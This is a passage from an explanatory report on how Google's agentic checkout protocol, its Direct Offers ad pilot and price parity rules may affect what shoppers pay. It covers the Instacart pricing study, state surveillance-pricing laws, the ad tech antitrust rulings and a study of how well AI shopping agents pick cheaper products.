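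When a shopper links an account, however, Google includes the shopper's token in every request to create, update or complete a checkout, according to its linking guide. The seller therefore knows whose account it is before returning the first price, and can consult everything in its own records.

| Data | First version to include it | When Google sends it, according to its guides |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email, phone | January 11 | At "Pay with GPay" |
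| Token for a linked account | January 11 | From the first request |
| City or ZIP code | January 11, in the delivery address | From the first request |
| Free-text intent | April 8 | Not in the examples |
| Claimed eligibility | April 8 | Not in the examples |
| Signals about device and network | April 8 | Mostly at completion |
| Campaign and click identifiers | April 8 | Not in the examples |

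Google's advice on the consent screen is also out of date. An earlier version of its *Identity linking* guide required one scope, or permission, for checkout sessions, and recommended a single screen with wording such as "Allow Google to manage your checkout sessions". The current guide requires a second scope, which lets Google read order data, but recommends the same sentence. A shopper who saw only those words wouldn't know about the second permission. Sellers can use fuller wording, such as the standard's own example about order history.

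Google also recommends an optional method called Streamlined Linking, which lets shoppers connect or create an account with a seller without leaving Google's pages. This makes it easier for the seller to recognize them before setting a price.

These guides describe what sellers' developers should expect, but they don't record live traffic. Shoppers can't check that traffic by inspecting their browsers, because the requests go from Google's servers to the seller's.

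### What sellers are known to do

Google tells sellers in its FAQ that they hold the customer's information "just as you would for a direct purchase". It also plans to let shoppers opt in to marketing during checkout. A seller can therefore use the record of one order when setting the price of the shopper's next, particularly if the shopper links an account in between.

The evidence here does not show whether any seller uses shopper data this way through UCP. The letter that Senator Warren's office published came eight days before Google's checkout opened, so it could not report what sellers did there. Owens's examples have been hypothetical, and the Instacart price tests took place outside the protocol. Walmart has promised not to use the data this way.

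A researcher could fairly easily test whether a shop's prices vary with the shopper data it receives. The standard lets any agent with a public profile approach a participating shop, so the researcher could send pairs of requests that differed only in ZIP code, intent or claimed membership, and compare the prices returned. They would have to repeat each pair many times to rule out sales and ordinary price changes. A shop might also treat an unfamiliar agent differently from Google, and testing prices for linked accounts would require volunteers with real purchase histories.

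## Targeted discounts, member prices and upselling

When the shoe seller gave Ben $15 off and charged Ana the listed $100, neither paid more than the price on the seller's website, but Ana paid more than Ben. Economists call this price discrimination, which means charging people different prices for the same thing for reasons other than cost. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing. Cinemas practice it when they sell cheaper tickets to students, as do supermarkets when they print coupons for some customers.

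Direct Offers, the advertising pilot that Google announced alongside UCP, is built around selective discounts of this kind.

### How Direct Offers works

Srinivasan (2026), in *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed*, gives the example of someone who asks AI Mode for a stylish rug for a busy dining room, adding that they host a lot of dinner parties and want something easy to clean. AI Mode would list suitable rugs anyway. With Direct Offers, a seller can add a discount to its listing:

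1. The seller enters the offer, such as 20% off, in the settings of its Google Ads campaign.
2. A shopper tells AI Mode what they want.
3. Google's AI decides whether the offer is relevant.
4. If it is, the shopper sees the discount with the label "Sponsored deal".

The seller sets the size of the discount, and Google decides which shoppers see it. Trade publications only partly explain how Google decides. PPC Land's *Google unveils shopping ads in AI Mode, doubling down on conversational commerce* lists the context of the search, the relevance of the product and "competitive dynamics" as factors. According to CEW UK's *Google pilots AI-powered 'Direct Offers' for retailers*, Gemini uses signals from shoppers' conversations and clicks. Neither article mentions estimates of what a shopper would be willing to pay.

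Google's announcement describes the intended audience for the offers in two ways. In one passage, they are for "shoppers who are ready to buy". If those shoppers would have paid full price, the seller is giving money away. In another, the shopper is "only ready to buy if you're getting a great deal". A discount for that person wins a sale the seller would otherwise lose, and the seller has good reason to show it only to such shoppers.

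### Changes to the pilot since January

The pilot's first participants were Petco, e.l.f. Cosmetics, Samsonite, Rugs USA and some Shopify merchants, and the first offers were price cuts. In February, Google said it was expanding the pilot. WrittenlyHub's *Google Reveals AI Mode Ads and Native Checkout in 2026 Commerce Vision* reported that the new offer types included loyalty benefits and product bundles.

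On May 20, Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) named Chewy, Gap and L'Oréal among the brands that had used the pilot, and said sellers would be able to upload giveaways and local coupons as well as discounts. Booking and Expedia would soon be able to show offers while people planned trips. Google also connected Direct Offers to UCP's checkout, so shoppers could accept a deal and pay without leaving Google.

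The May plans would also let Google's software make more of the decisions. Sellers would supply a list of eligible products and "guardrails" limiting what the software could offer, and Gemini would "construct a deal" to suit the search. Search Engine Land's *Google expands Direct Offers with AI-generated bundles, native checkout and travel deals* (2026) described these deals as personalized offers based on search intent. In January, a seller that entered 20% off knew what any shopper with the offer would pay. Under the May design, Gemini can choose among several deals, which brings Google closer to setting what a particular person pays, although only within the seller's limits.

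### How a discount for one shopper can cost another

Suppose Ana and Ben want the same lamp, which costs the seller $50. Ana would pay up to $100 for it and Ben up to $80. The seller can charge everyone the same price, or it can list the lamp at $100 and use Direct Offers to give Ben 20% off.

| Pricing | Ana pays | Ben pays | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for everyone | $100 | doesn't buy | $50 |
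| $80 for everyone | $80 | $80 | $60 |
| $100 list price, with 20% off for Ben | $100 | $80 | $80 |

The best single price for the seller is $80, which earns it $30 each from Ana and Ben. With the targeted offer, it earns $50 from Ana and $30 from Ben. Ben pays $80 either way, but Ana pays $100 instead of $80. The seller sells two lamps in both cases, so its extra $20 in profit comes entirely from Ana. The list price is $100 on both Google and the seller's own website, so the targeted offer doesn't break Google's rule against higher prices.

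Now suppose there are three shoppers like Ana and one like Ben. The seller earns 3 × $50 = $150 by charging everyone $100 and 4 × $30 = $120 by charging everyone $80, so it would charge $100 even if Direct Offers didn't exist. Offering Ben 20% off raises its profit to $180, and the others still pay $100. Ben gets a lamp he would otherwise have gone without, but he gains very little at $80, since that is all the lamp is worth to him. A 25% offer would leave him $5 better off and still earn the seller $175.

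The result depends on the mix of shoppers. Let *H* be the number who would pay $100 and *L* the number who would pay only $80. A single price of $100 is more profitable than a single price of $80 when

50*H* > 30(*H* + *L*), which simplifies to *H* > 1.5*L*.

If shoppers like Ana outnumber shoppers like Ben by more than three to two, the offer adds sales without raising anyone's price. Below that ratio, the offer gives the seller a reason to raise its list price from $80 to $100.

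The seller also needs Google's software to tell the two kinds of shopper apart. Suppose the software showed each of them the offer at random, half the time. Ana would always buy, at $100 or $80, for an average profit of $40. Ben would buy only when he saw the offer, for an average of $15. The total of $55 is less than the $60 the seller could earn by charging everyone $80. Changing how often the offer appears at random would never raise the total above $60. The higher list price earns the seller more only if the targeting is better than chance, so what Google can infer from a conversation matters even if sellers use it only for discounts.

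These examples leave out competition. If another shop sells the lamp for $85, Ana can buy it there, and the first seller can't keep its price at $100 for long. The examples also assume that Ana never learns about Ben's offer and can't get it herself by, say, telling AI Mode that she is looking for a bargain.

Google's statement that Direct Offers "cannot be used to raise prices" is true of the offer itself, which can only reduce the list price. But the seller sets the list price, and can set it higher if it knows that reluctant shoppers will see a discount. Google's denial therefore fits the case with three Anas much better than the case with one. It isn't clear which case is more common, because nobody appears to have published a comparison of sellers' list prices before and after they joined the pilot.

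The law firm Steptoe's *Limits on Surveillance Pricing* makes the economic case for targeted discounts with the example of a business that sends a customer a coupon for a product they haven't bought in several months. If the coupon works, the customer buys something they otherwise wouldn't have, and both sides gain. This is like the lamp example with three Anas, where the list price stays the same. The argument is weaker if the business raises its regular price because it can send coupons to customers who won't pay the higher price.

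The Interline, a fashion technology publication, argued in January that Direct Offers showed how close personalized discounts are to surveillance pricing. It expected offers and prices to vary between shoppers in ways that outsiders couldn't examine.

### Member prices

A member price is usually easier to see. If the seller charges $100 and advertises an $80 price for members, Ana can join and pay $80 too, which brings the seller's profit back to $60. The seller makes more only if people like Ana don't join, perhaps because they dislike marketing emails or can't be bothered to create an account. Membership separates shoppers by how much effort and information they are willing to give, which is a less accurate guide to what they would pay than a conversation about the lamp.

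In return for member prices, customers also give the seller data, since every purchase adds to their history. Sellers can use that history to choose coupons for each member, as loyalty schemes often do, so two people with the same card can pay different amounts for cereal. Kelley Drye's *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect* quotes a warning from the state's attorney general, Letitia James, that algorithmic pricing is "most commonly" found in apps and loyalty programs that use customer data to tailor discounts or prices. These coupons can give Ana and Ben different prices, much as Direct Offers can, but the seller does the targeting.

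A single member price open to everyone deserves much less suspicion than individual coupons, although both are called loyalty benefits. In January, Google said it would add loyalty rewards to UCP purchases in the coming months, and in its technical material it promised shoppers "the best value inclusive of your member benefits". Google did not specify in either statement which kind of benefit it meant.

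### Upselling

Upselling, as with the $300 suitcase, changes which product a person buys, not its price. A shopper may be happier with the more expensive product, but loses out if the recommendation is misleading or the cheaper one becomes hard to find.

*The Harm to Consumers and Sellers from Universal Commerce Protocol*, an article on the economics and competition policy site The Sling, says upselling "occurs ubiquitously" and treats price discrimination based on what people write to an AI as the greater concern. It compares a request for "running shoes" with one for lightweight shoes with a carbon plate and support for pronation, the inward roll of the foot. The longer request probably comes from a serious runner. A shop could reasonably use it to recommend better shoes, or it could guess that this person will pay more for the same pair.

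Bundles make it harder to tell a discount from an upsell. Suppose a shopper who wants a $100 pair of shoes is offered the shoes and a $20 pack of socks for $105. The offer is both a discount and an upsell, because the shopper saves $15 on the two items but spends $5 more than planned. Another shopper might be offered the same shoes with a $40 belt for $120, a saving of $20. There is no obvious way to say which shopper got the shoes more cheaply. When Gemini assembles bundles for individual searches, as Google planned in May, a comparison of listed prices will miss much of the difference between shoppers' offers.

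### The Instacart experiment

The best field evidence that shoppers can see different prices at the same moment comes from a study of Instacart, not UCP. Groundwork Collaborative, the group Owens runs, carried out the study, *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), with Consumer Reports and the nonprofit news organization More Perfect Union. It came out in December, a month before UCP.

The researchers ran five tests in September 2025 at three Safeway stores and two Target stores. In four of the tests, volunteers joined a video call, chose the same store on Instacart, and added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts at the same time. The researchers held the fifth test in person, in a conference room in Washington, D.C. For the Safeway stores, the volunteers selected in-store pickup so delivery wouldn't affect the prices. They took screenshots of their carts and stopped before paying.

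A total of 437 people sent in prices. The researchers discarded incomplete or incorrect submissions and analyzed 193. They found that:

- 74% of the items had more than one price, and some had five
- for those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and at most 23%
- the total for an identical basket varied by about 7% on average

At one Washington Safeway, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. The same basket at a Seattle Safeway cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93. Most shoppers fell into groups whose members all saw the same price for each item. The Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, had seven such groups.

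Groundwork estimated that the variation could make a difference of about $1,200 a year to a household of four, or 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. This probably overstates what most families could lose. The 7% appears to be the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets, so a family would have to get the highest total on every order to pay $1,200 more than a family that always got the lowest. If Instacart assigned shoppers to new groups for different products, as its response suggests, much of the difference would even out.

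Whether a price difference looks like an overcharge or a discount also depends on which price is used as the baseline. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw a box of Wheat Thins at $4.89, while 8% saw it at $3.99. Groundwork describes the higher price as 23% above the lower one, but the 8% could equally be described as getting 18% off the price most shoppers saw.

The study doesn't show that Instacart based prices on personal data. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender and income, and, in the Target tests, by how often people used Instacart. The differences were small and not statistically meaningful. These results don't rule out the use of data the researchers didn't collect, such as browsing history, but they fit Instacart's explanation that it assigned shoppers to price tests at random.

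Instacart responded that most customers saw the standard price and that only ten retailers took part in the tests, which it said didn't use personal or demographic data. However, it said that makers of packaged goods who advertise on Instacart "may use behavioral data" to decide on discounts or promotional offers. Instacart therefore rejected personalized prices but accepted personalized discounts, much as Google later did with Direct Offers.

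The study also found discounts that differed only in appearance. Everyone at one Washington Safeway saw Heinz ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59, so the apparent saving ranged from 30 to 60 cents. A seller on any platform could use this method to make a discount more persuasive without changing what anyone pays.

Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and didn't control the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged copying Target's public prices, adding a charge, and testing how large the charge should be. Instacart ended its price experiments on December 22, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025).

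Sellers could do the same through UCP, since the seller's server supplies each shopper's price and the shopper sees only that price. The Instacart study shows that a large shopping service was willing to do this for ordinary groceries, and that documenting it took more than a hundred volunteers acting at once. The study gives much less support to Owens's prediction that companies would set prices based on shoppers' conversations.

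### The FTC's findings

In 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies that sell pricing technology to provide information about services that could set prices from personal data. According to Groundwork Collaborative's summary of the FTC's preliminary 2025 findings, these intermediaries could use detailed information about individuals to set different prices. The Trump administration then shelved the investigation.

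A vendor can have this ability without its clients using it to charge anyone more. PYMNTS, a payments news site, goes further and reports that the FTC documented the use of surveillance pricing for clothes, beauty products and home goods, which people buy through UCP from sellers such as Wayfair and Sephora. But the FTC began its inquiry well before UCP existed, so its findings concern pricing software that sellers could already buy.

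### New York's disclosure law

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act covers more kinds of discount than most of the newer laws. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A* says that a business that uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set a price must display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" beside that price. Personal data means anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device.

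The act has no general exception for discounts or loyalty prices. It exempts insurers, many financial companies, and prices below those in a customer's existing subscription. Data Protection Report's *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Law* (2025) gives the example of a restaurant that texts a passer-by an offer of 10% off soup and a sandwich. The restaurant would have to include the notice because it used a phone number and a location to send the coupon.

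Direct Offers resembles that coupon. The seller sets a fixed discount, and software uses information about a person to decide who gets it. On this reading, a New Yorker who received 20% off because of a conversation in AI Mode should see the notice, at least if the conversation is linked to their account or device. Google or a seller could argue that the algorithm only chose the audience for an advertisement and that a person had already set the price. That argument would be harder to make for a deal that Gemini constructed itself. It is also unclear under the act whether Google or the seller would have to display the notice.

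The notice wouldn't help Ana because she wouldn't see it. She would see only the ordinary $100 list price, which is the same for everyone without an offer. Ben would see the notice beside his $80 price because the software used his data to give him the discount. But he wouldn't learn from it whether his data had raised or lowered his price, a weakness that Groundwork Collaborative also points out.

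If a business breaks the law, the attorney general must first send a letter demanding that it stop. If it continues, a court can fine it up to $1,000 for each violation.

### The bans of 2026

In 2026, Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey became the first states to restrict personalized pricing rather than only require its disclosure. At least eleven states had considered similar bills, according to States Newsroom's *States begin banning 'surveillance pricing' that uses personal data to charge more* (2026). In September, Seattle barred large grocers from using personal data to change prices, and in November, New York City's council approved a ban for all types of retailer, according to Berthiaume's *New York City bans surveillance pricing* (2026).

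| Law | Status on December 5, 2026 | Who or what it covers | Discounts and loyalty prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State disclosure act | In force | Most businesses | Mostly covered |
| Maryland | In force since October 1 | Large grocery stores and food delivery services | Exempt |
| Connecticut | Signed in June | Retailers of physical goods and delivery services | Discounts exempt |
| New Jersey | Signed in July | Groceries | Exempt in the bill as it stood in May |
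| New York City | Approved by the council in November | All types of retailer | Exempt if "legitimate and transparent" |
| New York State ban | Awaiting the governor's decision | Most businesses | "Bona fide" discounts exempt |

Maryland's law prohibits food retailers from using personal data to set a higher price for a particular consumer. Venable's *Maryland Leads Wave of State Surveillance Pricing Regulation* (2026) lists exceptions for promotions, loyalty benefits and temporary discounts. Skadden's *Maryland Becomes the First State to Restrict Surveillance Pricing* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $10,000 for a violation and $25,000 for a repeat violation. A business has 45 days to correct a violation before the state can act.

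A ban on higher prices needs a baseline price to compare them with. Ro, in *Maryland enacts a first-of-its-kind surveillance pricing law, but there are loopholes*, says the baseline price and the exemption for loyalty programs are open questions. Gadget Review's *Maryland Bans "Surveillance Pricing," But Loopholes Leave Shoppers Vulnerable* says that because the law sets no baseline, a retailer can present every price as a discount. A grocer could raise its list price and send most of its customers coupons of different sizes. The few without coupons would pay the most, and the grocer could argue that it had only lowered prices.

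Connecticut's law applies to many more of the goods sold through UCP, including lamps. It bans customized prices based on personal data but exempts discounts. Venable also describes a required notice for online prices: "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED BY A PRICE SETTING DEVICE USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". This is more informative than New York's notice because it includes the direction of the change. But neither Ana nor Ben would see it, since Ben's price went down and the seller didn't use Ana's data to set the list price.

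Colorado's legislature passed a broader bill, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on June 2. He objected that it "would punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices", according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that had testified for the bill, disagreed. Its *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) cites the bill's exemptions for a long list of consumer discounts. Legislators had also amended the bill to allow loyalty programs before the veto.

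Polis argued more broadly that many people in Colorado would lose discounts. He is right in the case of three Anas and one Ben, because a ban on targeted discounts would leave the list price at $100 and Ben without a lamp. With one Ana and one Ben, the seller would charge everyone $80 under the same ban, so Ana would save $20 and Ben would lose nothing. A law that exempts all discounts lets Ben buy the lamp in the larger group, but it also lets the seller charge Ana $100 in the smaller one.

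New York City's exemption could be stricter than the others, depending on how officials interpret "transparent". Berthiaume's examples are two-for-one deals, loyalty programs and discounts for veterans and students, all of which have conditions that a seller can publish. A shopper can't look up the conditions for a Direct Offer, because Google's AI decides case by case when to show it. The city can fine a company up to $1,000 for each consumer or transaction affected.

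New York State's One Fair Price Act, a bill that legislators passed in early June, would replace much of the existing disclosure system with a ban. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) describes a ban on any algorithm that uses personal data, even in part, to offer customers different prices for the same goods. The bill exempts genuine discounts, including loyalty programs, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). The Senate majority leader, Andrea Stewart-Cousins, told BTPM (2026), a public broadcaster in Buffalo, that legislators weren't trying to capture "loyalty programs and legitimate discounts".

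The ban could be weaker for Direct Offers than the law it amends. New York may already require a notice with a targeted 20% discount. If the discount counts as genuine under the new act, it would be legal, and the seller might no longer have to disclose that it used personal data. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to decide whether to sign the act.

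## Google's rule against higher prices

Google's main defense in January was a rule that sellers may not show higher prices on Google than on their own websites. Merchant Center has had similar rules for years, and Search Engine Journal connected Google's statement to them. The Sling treated the defense as an admission, arguing that this is a price parity rule, which stops a seller from charging more on one channel than on another, and that such rules can keep prices up.

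### What has to match

The price in a seller's feed must match the price on the product's landing page, the page that opens when shoppers click a listing. Google's *Price [price]*, the help page for this part of the feed, also requires the same amount at checkout. Anyone in the country where the listing appears must be able to buy at that price. The seller can require buyers to open an account first, but only if signing up is free and simple.

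Google's *Merchant Center product data specification update 2025* (2025) requires sellers, from July 1, 2025, to keep member prices out of the ordinary price fields, even when membership is free, and to submit them through a loyalty attribute where Google offers one. If a lamp costs $100, or $80 for members, the seller submits $100 as the price and $80 as the member price. A discounted price can go in the ordinary field only if every shopper can get it.

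Shipping has its own field too. Sellers must include any service, processing or handling fee in the shipping cost unless the landing page price already includes it, so buyers shouldn't first see the fee at the last step. Prices in the United States and Canada exclude sales tax, while those in Britain, Australia, India and many other countries include the local equivalent. Google's January statement covered prices but didn't mention delivery. A lamp listed at $100 on both Google and the seller's site could still have a different total cost on each if the delivery charges differed.

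Google's *How to fix*, a guide for sellers whose feed prices don't match their websites, answers Owens more directly than anything Google posted in January. It tells sellers not to change the price on a landing page according to the shopper's location, and adds: "do not change price based on cookies, browsers, devices, or any other factor." Read literally, this bans personalized pricing on the landing page.

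The line is less protective than it looks. It appears in a list of common causes of mismatched prices, and it covers landing pages, not the prices that a seller's server returns through UCP. Google also makes exceptions for member prices and for sellers in its regional pricing program. UCP's documentation lists pricing as one use of the shopper's location. A seller could therefore follow UCP while doing something Google tells sellers not to do on their own websites.

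### Checks and penalties

Google checks prices partly with software. Its crawler, the program that reads web pages for Google Search, can read the price in a landing page's code, and sellers can let Google use what it finds to correct their feeds. The crawler can also put an item in a cart to see whether the price changes, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

Google's reviewers also compare products with their landing pages by hand. If they find mismatches, Google warns the seller or withdraws the products. A seller that has fixed the problem can ask for a review, which takes seven business days. If Google has already withdrawn the products and the seller fails the review, it must wait another seven business days before trying again.

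In April 2021 Google extended its enforcement to the checkout pages on sellers' websites. It announced that a seller whose checkout price was higher than its landing page price would get a 28-day warning, after which Google could suspend the account. Guidance quoted by Search Engine Land allows a lower price in the cart when a promotion applies. In a separate *How to fix* guide, Google lists added fees and differences in value-added tax as common causes of higher prices at checkout.

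These checks work best for prices that everyone sees. A crawler has no purchase history or membership, so a shop that charged its regular customers more would probably pass. Google warns sellers that location-based pricing "may interfere with the crawler behavior", which suggests that the checks rely on the crawler and the shopper getting the same price. Google could more easily check prices in its own checkout, where it receives the seller's live price for each shopper. But its guidance on price accuracy describes comparisons between feeds, landing pages and sellers' own checkouts, and doesn't mention UCP sessions.

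### Bait prices and hidden surcharges

Suppose Google lists a lamp at $80, but a shopper who clicks on it finds that the shop charges $100. The $80 bait price wastes the shopper's time and takes attention from honest sellers whose lamps cost $90. Google prevents this by requiring the price in a shop's product feed to match the price on its landing page, and by banning increases at checkout.

In January, Google told Owens that it prohibits prices that are higher on Google than on the seller's site. A bait price is lower on Google, so the established case for price accuracy doesn't fully justify this rule.

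| Prices compared | What Google requires |
|---|---|
| Product feed and landing page | The same price |
| Landing page and the seller's own checkout | No increase at checkout |
| Google and the seller's own site | No higher price on Google |
| Google and other shops or platforms | Nothing in these price policies |

A different argument for the January rule is that it stops sellers from adding a surcharge for the convenience of buying in Gemini without shoppers noticing, at least in the listed price. Someone who buys the lamp there may never open the shop's website, and so wouldn't know that it costs $10 less on the site. Google could provide much of the same protection by allowing the surcharge and showing the website's price next to it, but shoppers would then have to compare the two each time.

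When every sale took place on the seller's website, the price on Google only advertised the price on the site, so the rule did little more than keep listings accurate. Checkout on Google gives shoppers a second place to buy, so the rule now also limits how a seller can set different prices on Google and on its own site. The Sling objects to this limit.

### Narrow and wide parity

Competition lawyers distinguish two kinds of price parity rule. A narrow rule covers only the seller's own website, so a shop that sells a lamp for $100 on the platform can't sell it for $90 on its own site. A wide rule also covers other platforms, so the shop couldn't sell the lamp for $90 through a rival marketplace or AI assistant. The Sling uses another common name for these rules, "most-favored-nation" clauses.

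Google says its rule prohibits prices "higher than what is reflected on their site, period." The Sling reads this more broadly, first as a ban on selling "at a lower price elsewhere" and later as a ban on advertising lower prices on other platforms. Google's statement doesn't support the broader reading, and neither do the Merchant Center price policies, which compare prices on Google only with those on the seller's own site. A shop could list a lamp at $100 on Google and on its own website and charge $90 on Walmart's marketplace without breaking those policies.

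Even the narrow rule can raise prices when the platform charges a fee. Suppose a seller needs to receive $90 for each lamp, and a platform takes 10% of each sale made through it. If the seller can set its prices freely, it charges $90 on its own site and $100 on the platform, which leaves it $90 after the fee. If it has to charge one price *p*, and half of its sales come from each channel, it needs

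(*p* + 0.9*p*) / 2 = 90, so *p* = 90 / 0.95 ≈ $94.74.

People who buy through the platform pay $5.26 less than they would have, and people who buy from the seller's site pay $4.74 more, which helps pay a fee for a service they didn't use.

| Platform's fee | Free pricing: own site | Free pricing: platform | One price for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| 10% | $90 | $100 | $94.74 |
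| 20% | $90 | $112.50 | $100 |

The larger harm comes when the platform raises its fee. Suppose the fee rises from 10% to 20%. If the seller can charge different prices, the price on the platform rises from $100 to $112.50 while the price on the seller's own site stays at $90, so many shoppers would buy direct and the platform would lose business. If the seller must charge the same price on both, that price rises from $94.74 to $100. Shoppers then save nothing by buying direct, so the platform has much less reason to keep its fee low.

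A wide rule would also protect the platform from its rivals. Suppose another assistant charges only 4%, so the seller needs a price of $93.75 there to receive $90. Under a wide rule, the seller couldn't pass the saving on to shoppers unless it also lowered its price on the first platform. The narrow rule allows the lower price but makes it less attractive, because the rival's price would be only 99 cents below the blended price of $94.74, rather than $6.25 below a platform price of $100.

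Sellers can probably soften the rule's effect. Google allows promotions to reduce the price in a shop's own cart, so a seller could list the lamp at $100 everywhere and offer direct buyers $10 off or a member price. Both options weaken the rule as a restraint on competition, but they also weaken it as a promise to shoppers, because someone who buys on Google at the listed price may still pay more than a direct customer.

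### What Google charges

In the example, the harm disappears when the fee is zero. It isn't clear whether Google charges one for UCP purchases. Search Engine Journal noted that the January announcement gave no details of a fee structure, and Google's help page on UCP checkout doesn't mention a commission. The seller collects the payment, so Google can't deduct a share before passing the money on, as many marketplaces do, but it could still bill the seller.

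Google charges for ads, and advertising can have the same effect as a commission. Suppose a seller needs $90 per lamp after advertising, and spends $10 on ads for each lamp it sells through Google. It must charge $100 for those lamps and $90 for the others, or $95 for all of them if the two groups are equal. But this was true before UCP. A shopper who clicked an ad reached the same landing page as everyone else, and Google already told sellers in its guidance not to show that shopper a higher price. Sellers can also appear in Google's free listings. If ads remain the only charge, the rule will affect prices in much the same way as before. A commission on each checkout would make The Sling's objection much stronger.

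### The ad tech ruling

The Sling compares the rule with one that Google unsuccessfully defended in a court case about the technology used to sell advertising space on websites. Website publishers used a Google program called DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP) to choose which ad filled each space. Bids came from several exchanges, including Google's own, AdX. A publisher could set a price floor, the lowest bid it would accept, and many set a higher floor for AdX than for competing exchanges.

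In 2019 Google introduced Unified Pricing Rules, under which a publisher's floor for AdX could be no higher than its floor for any competing exchange. Before then, a publisher could require $2 from AdX for a thousand views but only $1.50 from other exchanges. If AdX bid $1.90 and a rival bid $1.80, the rival won, and the publisher gave up ten cents to keep some of its business away from Google. With a floor of $1.50 for every exchange, AdX would win the same auction.

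Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in eastern Virginia held that these rules were anticompetitive. In a passage quoted by The Sling, she called the higher floors "a primary tool" that publishers had used to limit Google's dominance. Publishers disliked the new rules but "felt stuck" with DFP because Google had tied it to AdX. Brinkema ruled on April 17, 2025 (PPC Land, 2026). The Sling misdates the opinion to August 5, 2024, the day Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in a case about its search engine.

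Google's rule against higher prices does resemble its Unified Pricing Rules, since both stop Google's business customers from charging more through Google than they do elsewhere. But Unified Pricing Rules covered competing exchanges, which makes them closer to a wide parity rule. Publishers also had few alternatives, since Google held 91% of the market for publisher ad servers such as DFP. AdX took roughly a fifth of publishers' gross revenue, according to Rijo (2026) in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*. Google has announced no commission on UCP sales.

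The Sling anticipates part of this reply. It accepts that Google might cite Amazon as evidence against a Google monopoly in shopping, but argues that Google has a monopoly in search advertising and could use it to gain power over online shops. That is a reasonable concern about where AI Mode may lead, but it doesn't establish that shops now depend on Google's checkout as much as publishers depended on DFP, especially since most shops can't use it yet.

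On September 2, 2026, Brinkema refused to make Google sell AdX or DFP but accepted most of the two sides' proposals for changing how Google runs them. Google must withdraw Unified Pricing Rules, as it had offered to do, and publishers will again be able to set different price floors for different bidders. The Department of Justice (2026) called the result "substantial relief" and said it was still considering its options. Montoya (2026) was less impressed, noting in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that the restrictions will last six years and much depends on a court-appointed monitor.

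The parties hadn't agreed on the text of a final judgment by October 6. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) reported that they disagreed about deadlines, the monitor's powers and access to data. The remedies concern display advertising on websites, so they don't require Google to change its rule for shops.

The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising technology, in a decision that covers Unified Pricing Rules among other practices. PPC Land reported that Google challenged the decision in court in January 2026.

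### The Amazon cases

Amazon is a closer comparison in one respect, because it sells goods to shoppers. According to The Sling, Amazon dropped a price parity policy in Europe in 2013, after several competition authorities investigated it, and in the United States in 2019, under pressure from Senator Richard Blumenthal and others.

The FTC alleges that Amazon continued to enforce the policy in the United States by other means. When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, one of them usually gets the Buy Box, the main purchase button on the page. The complaint describes an internal mechanism called "Select Competitor – Featured Offer Disqualification". According to The Sling, a seller that charged less on another site could lose its eligibility for the Buy Box, even though no written rule prohibited the lower price.

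A court has yet to decide whether that is true or whether it is illegal. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reported in September 2026 that the monopolization trial against Amazon was still to come. Amazon also charges sellers a commission on each sale, a kind of fee that a parity rule can protect.

If the FTC's account is right, Merchant Center's written policies can't be used to determine whether Google has a wide parity rule. Google could put one in its contracts with large retailers, or show a product less often in AI Mode when it costs less somewhere else. There is no public evidence that it does either. Warren asked about the contracts in February. A researcher could investigate the second possibility by lowering a product's price on another platform and recording whether AI Mode still recommends the original listing.

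## Whether shopping agents push prices up or down

Ana would pay up to $100 for a lamp, but a seller can't charge her that much if she knows another shop sells it for $85. To know that, she first has to find the other shop. Suppose every shop charges $80, and checking one more takes Ana ten minutes, which she values at $5. A shop she is already looking at can charge her $84, because she would spend $5 worth of time to save $4. If every shop raises its price to $84, one of them can then try $88. Prices can keep rising this way until people would rather go without the lamp.

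The main economic argument that shopping agents will lower prices is that they can check many shops with almost no effort. The shop that charges $84 then loses Ana to one that charges $80, and a shop that tries $79 wins customers from both. Even The Sling acknowledges that buying across platforms could improve comparison shopping, although it argues that Google's price rule hinders this. The narrow rule Google has described would still let one shop undercut another.

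Researchers have examined three reasons shopping agents might not lower prices: agents may choose badly, platforms may steer shoppers, and sellers' pricing software may learn to keep prices high. None of these experiments tested Google's checkout, where a person still picks the product and confirms the purchase.

### How well agents choose

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and let AI models buy from it. Each page showed eight products of one type, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The researchers shuffled the positions, changed the prices and ratings, and added badges at random to measure each change's effect separately. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

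When the eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, the models usually found the cheaper one, but GPT-4.1 missed it about 9% of the time. Older models did much worse. With a 1% discount, GPT-4o failed in more than 25% of trials and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in more than 63%. A shopper loses very little by missing a 1% discount, but the effect on sellers is larger because they have less reason to cut prices if agents often overlook the cuts.

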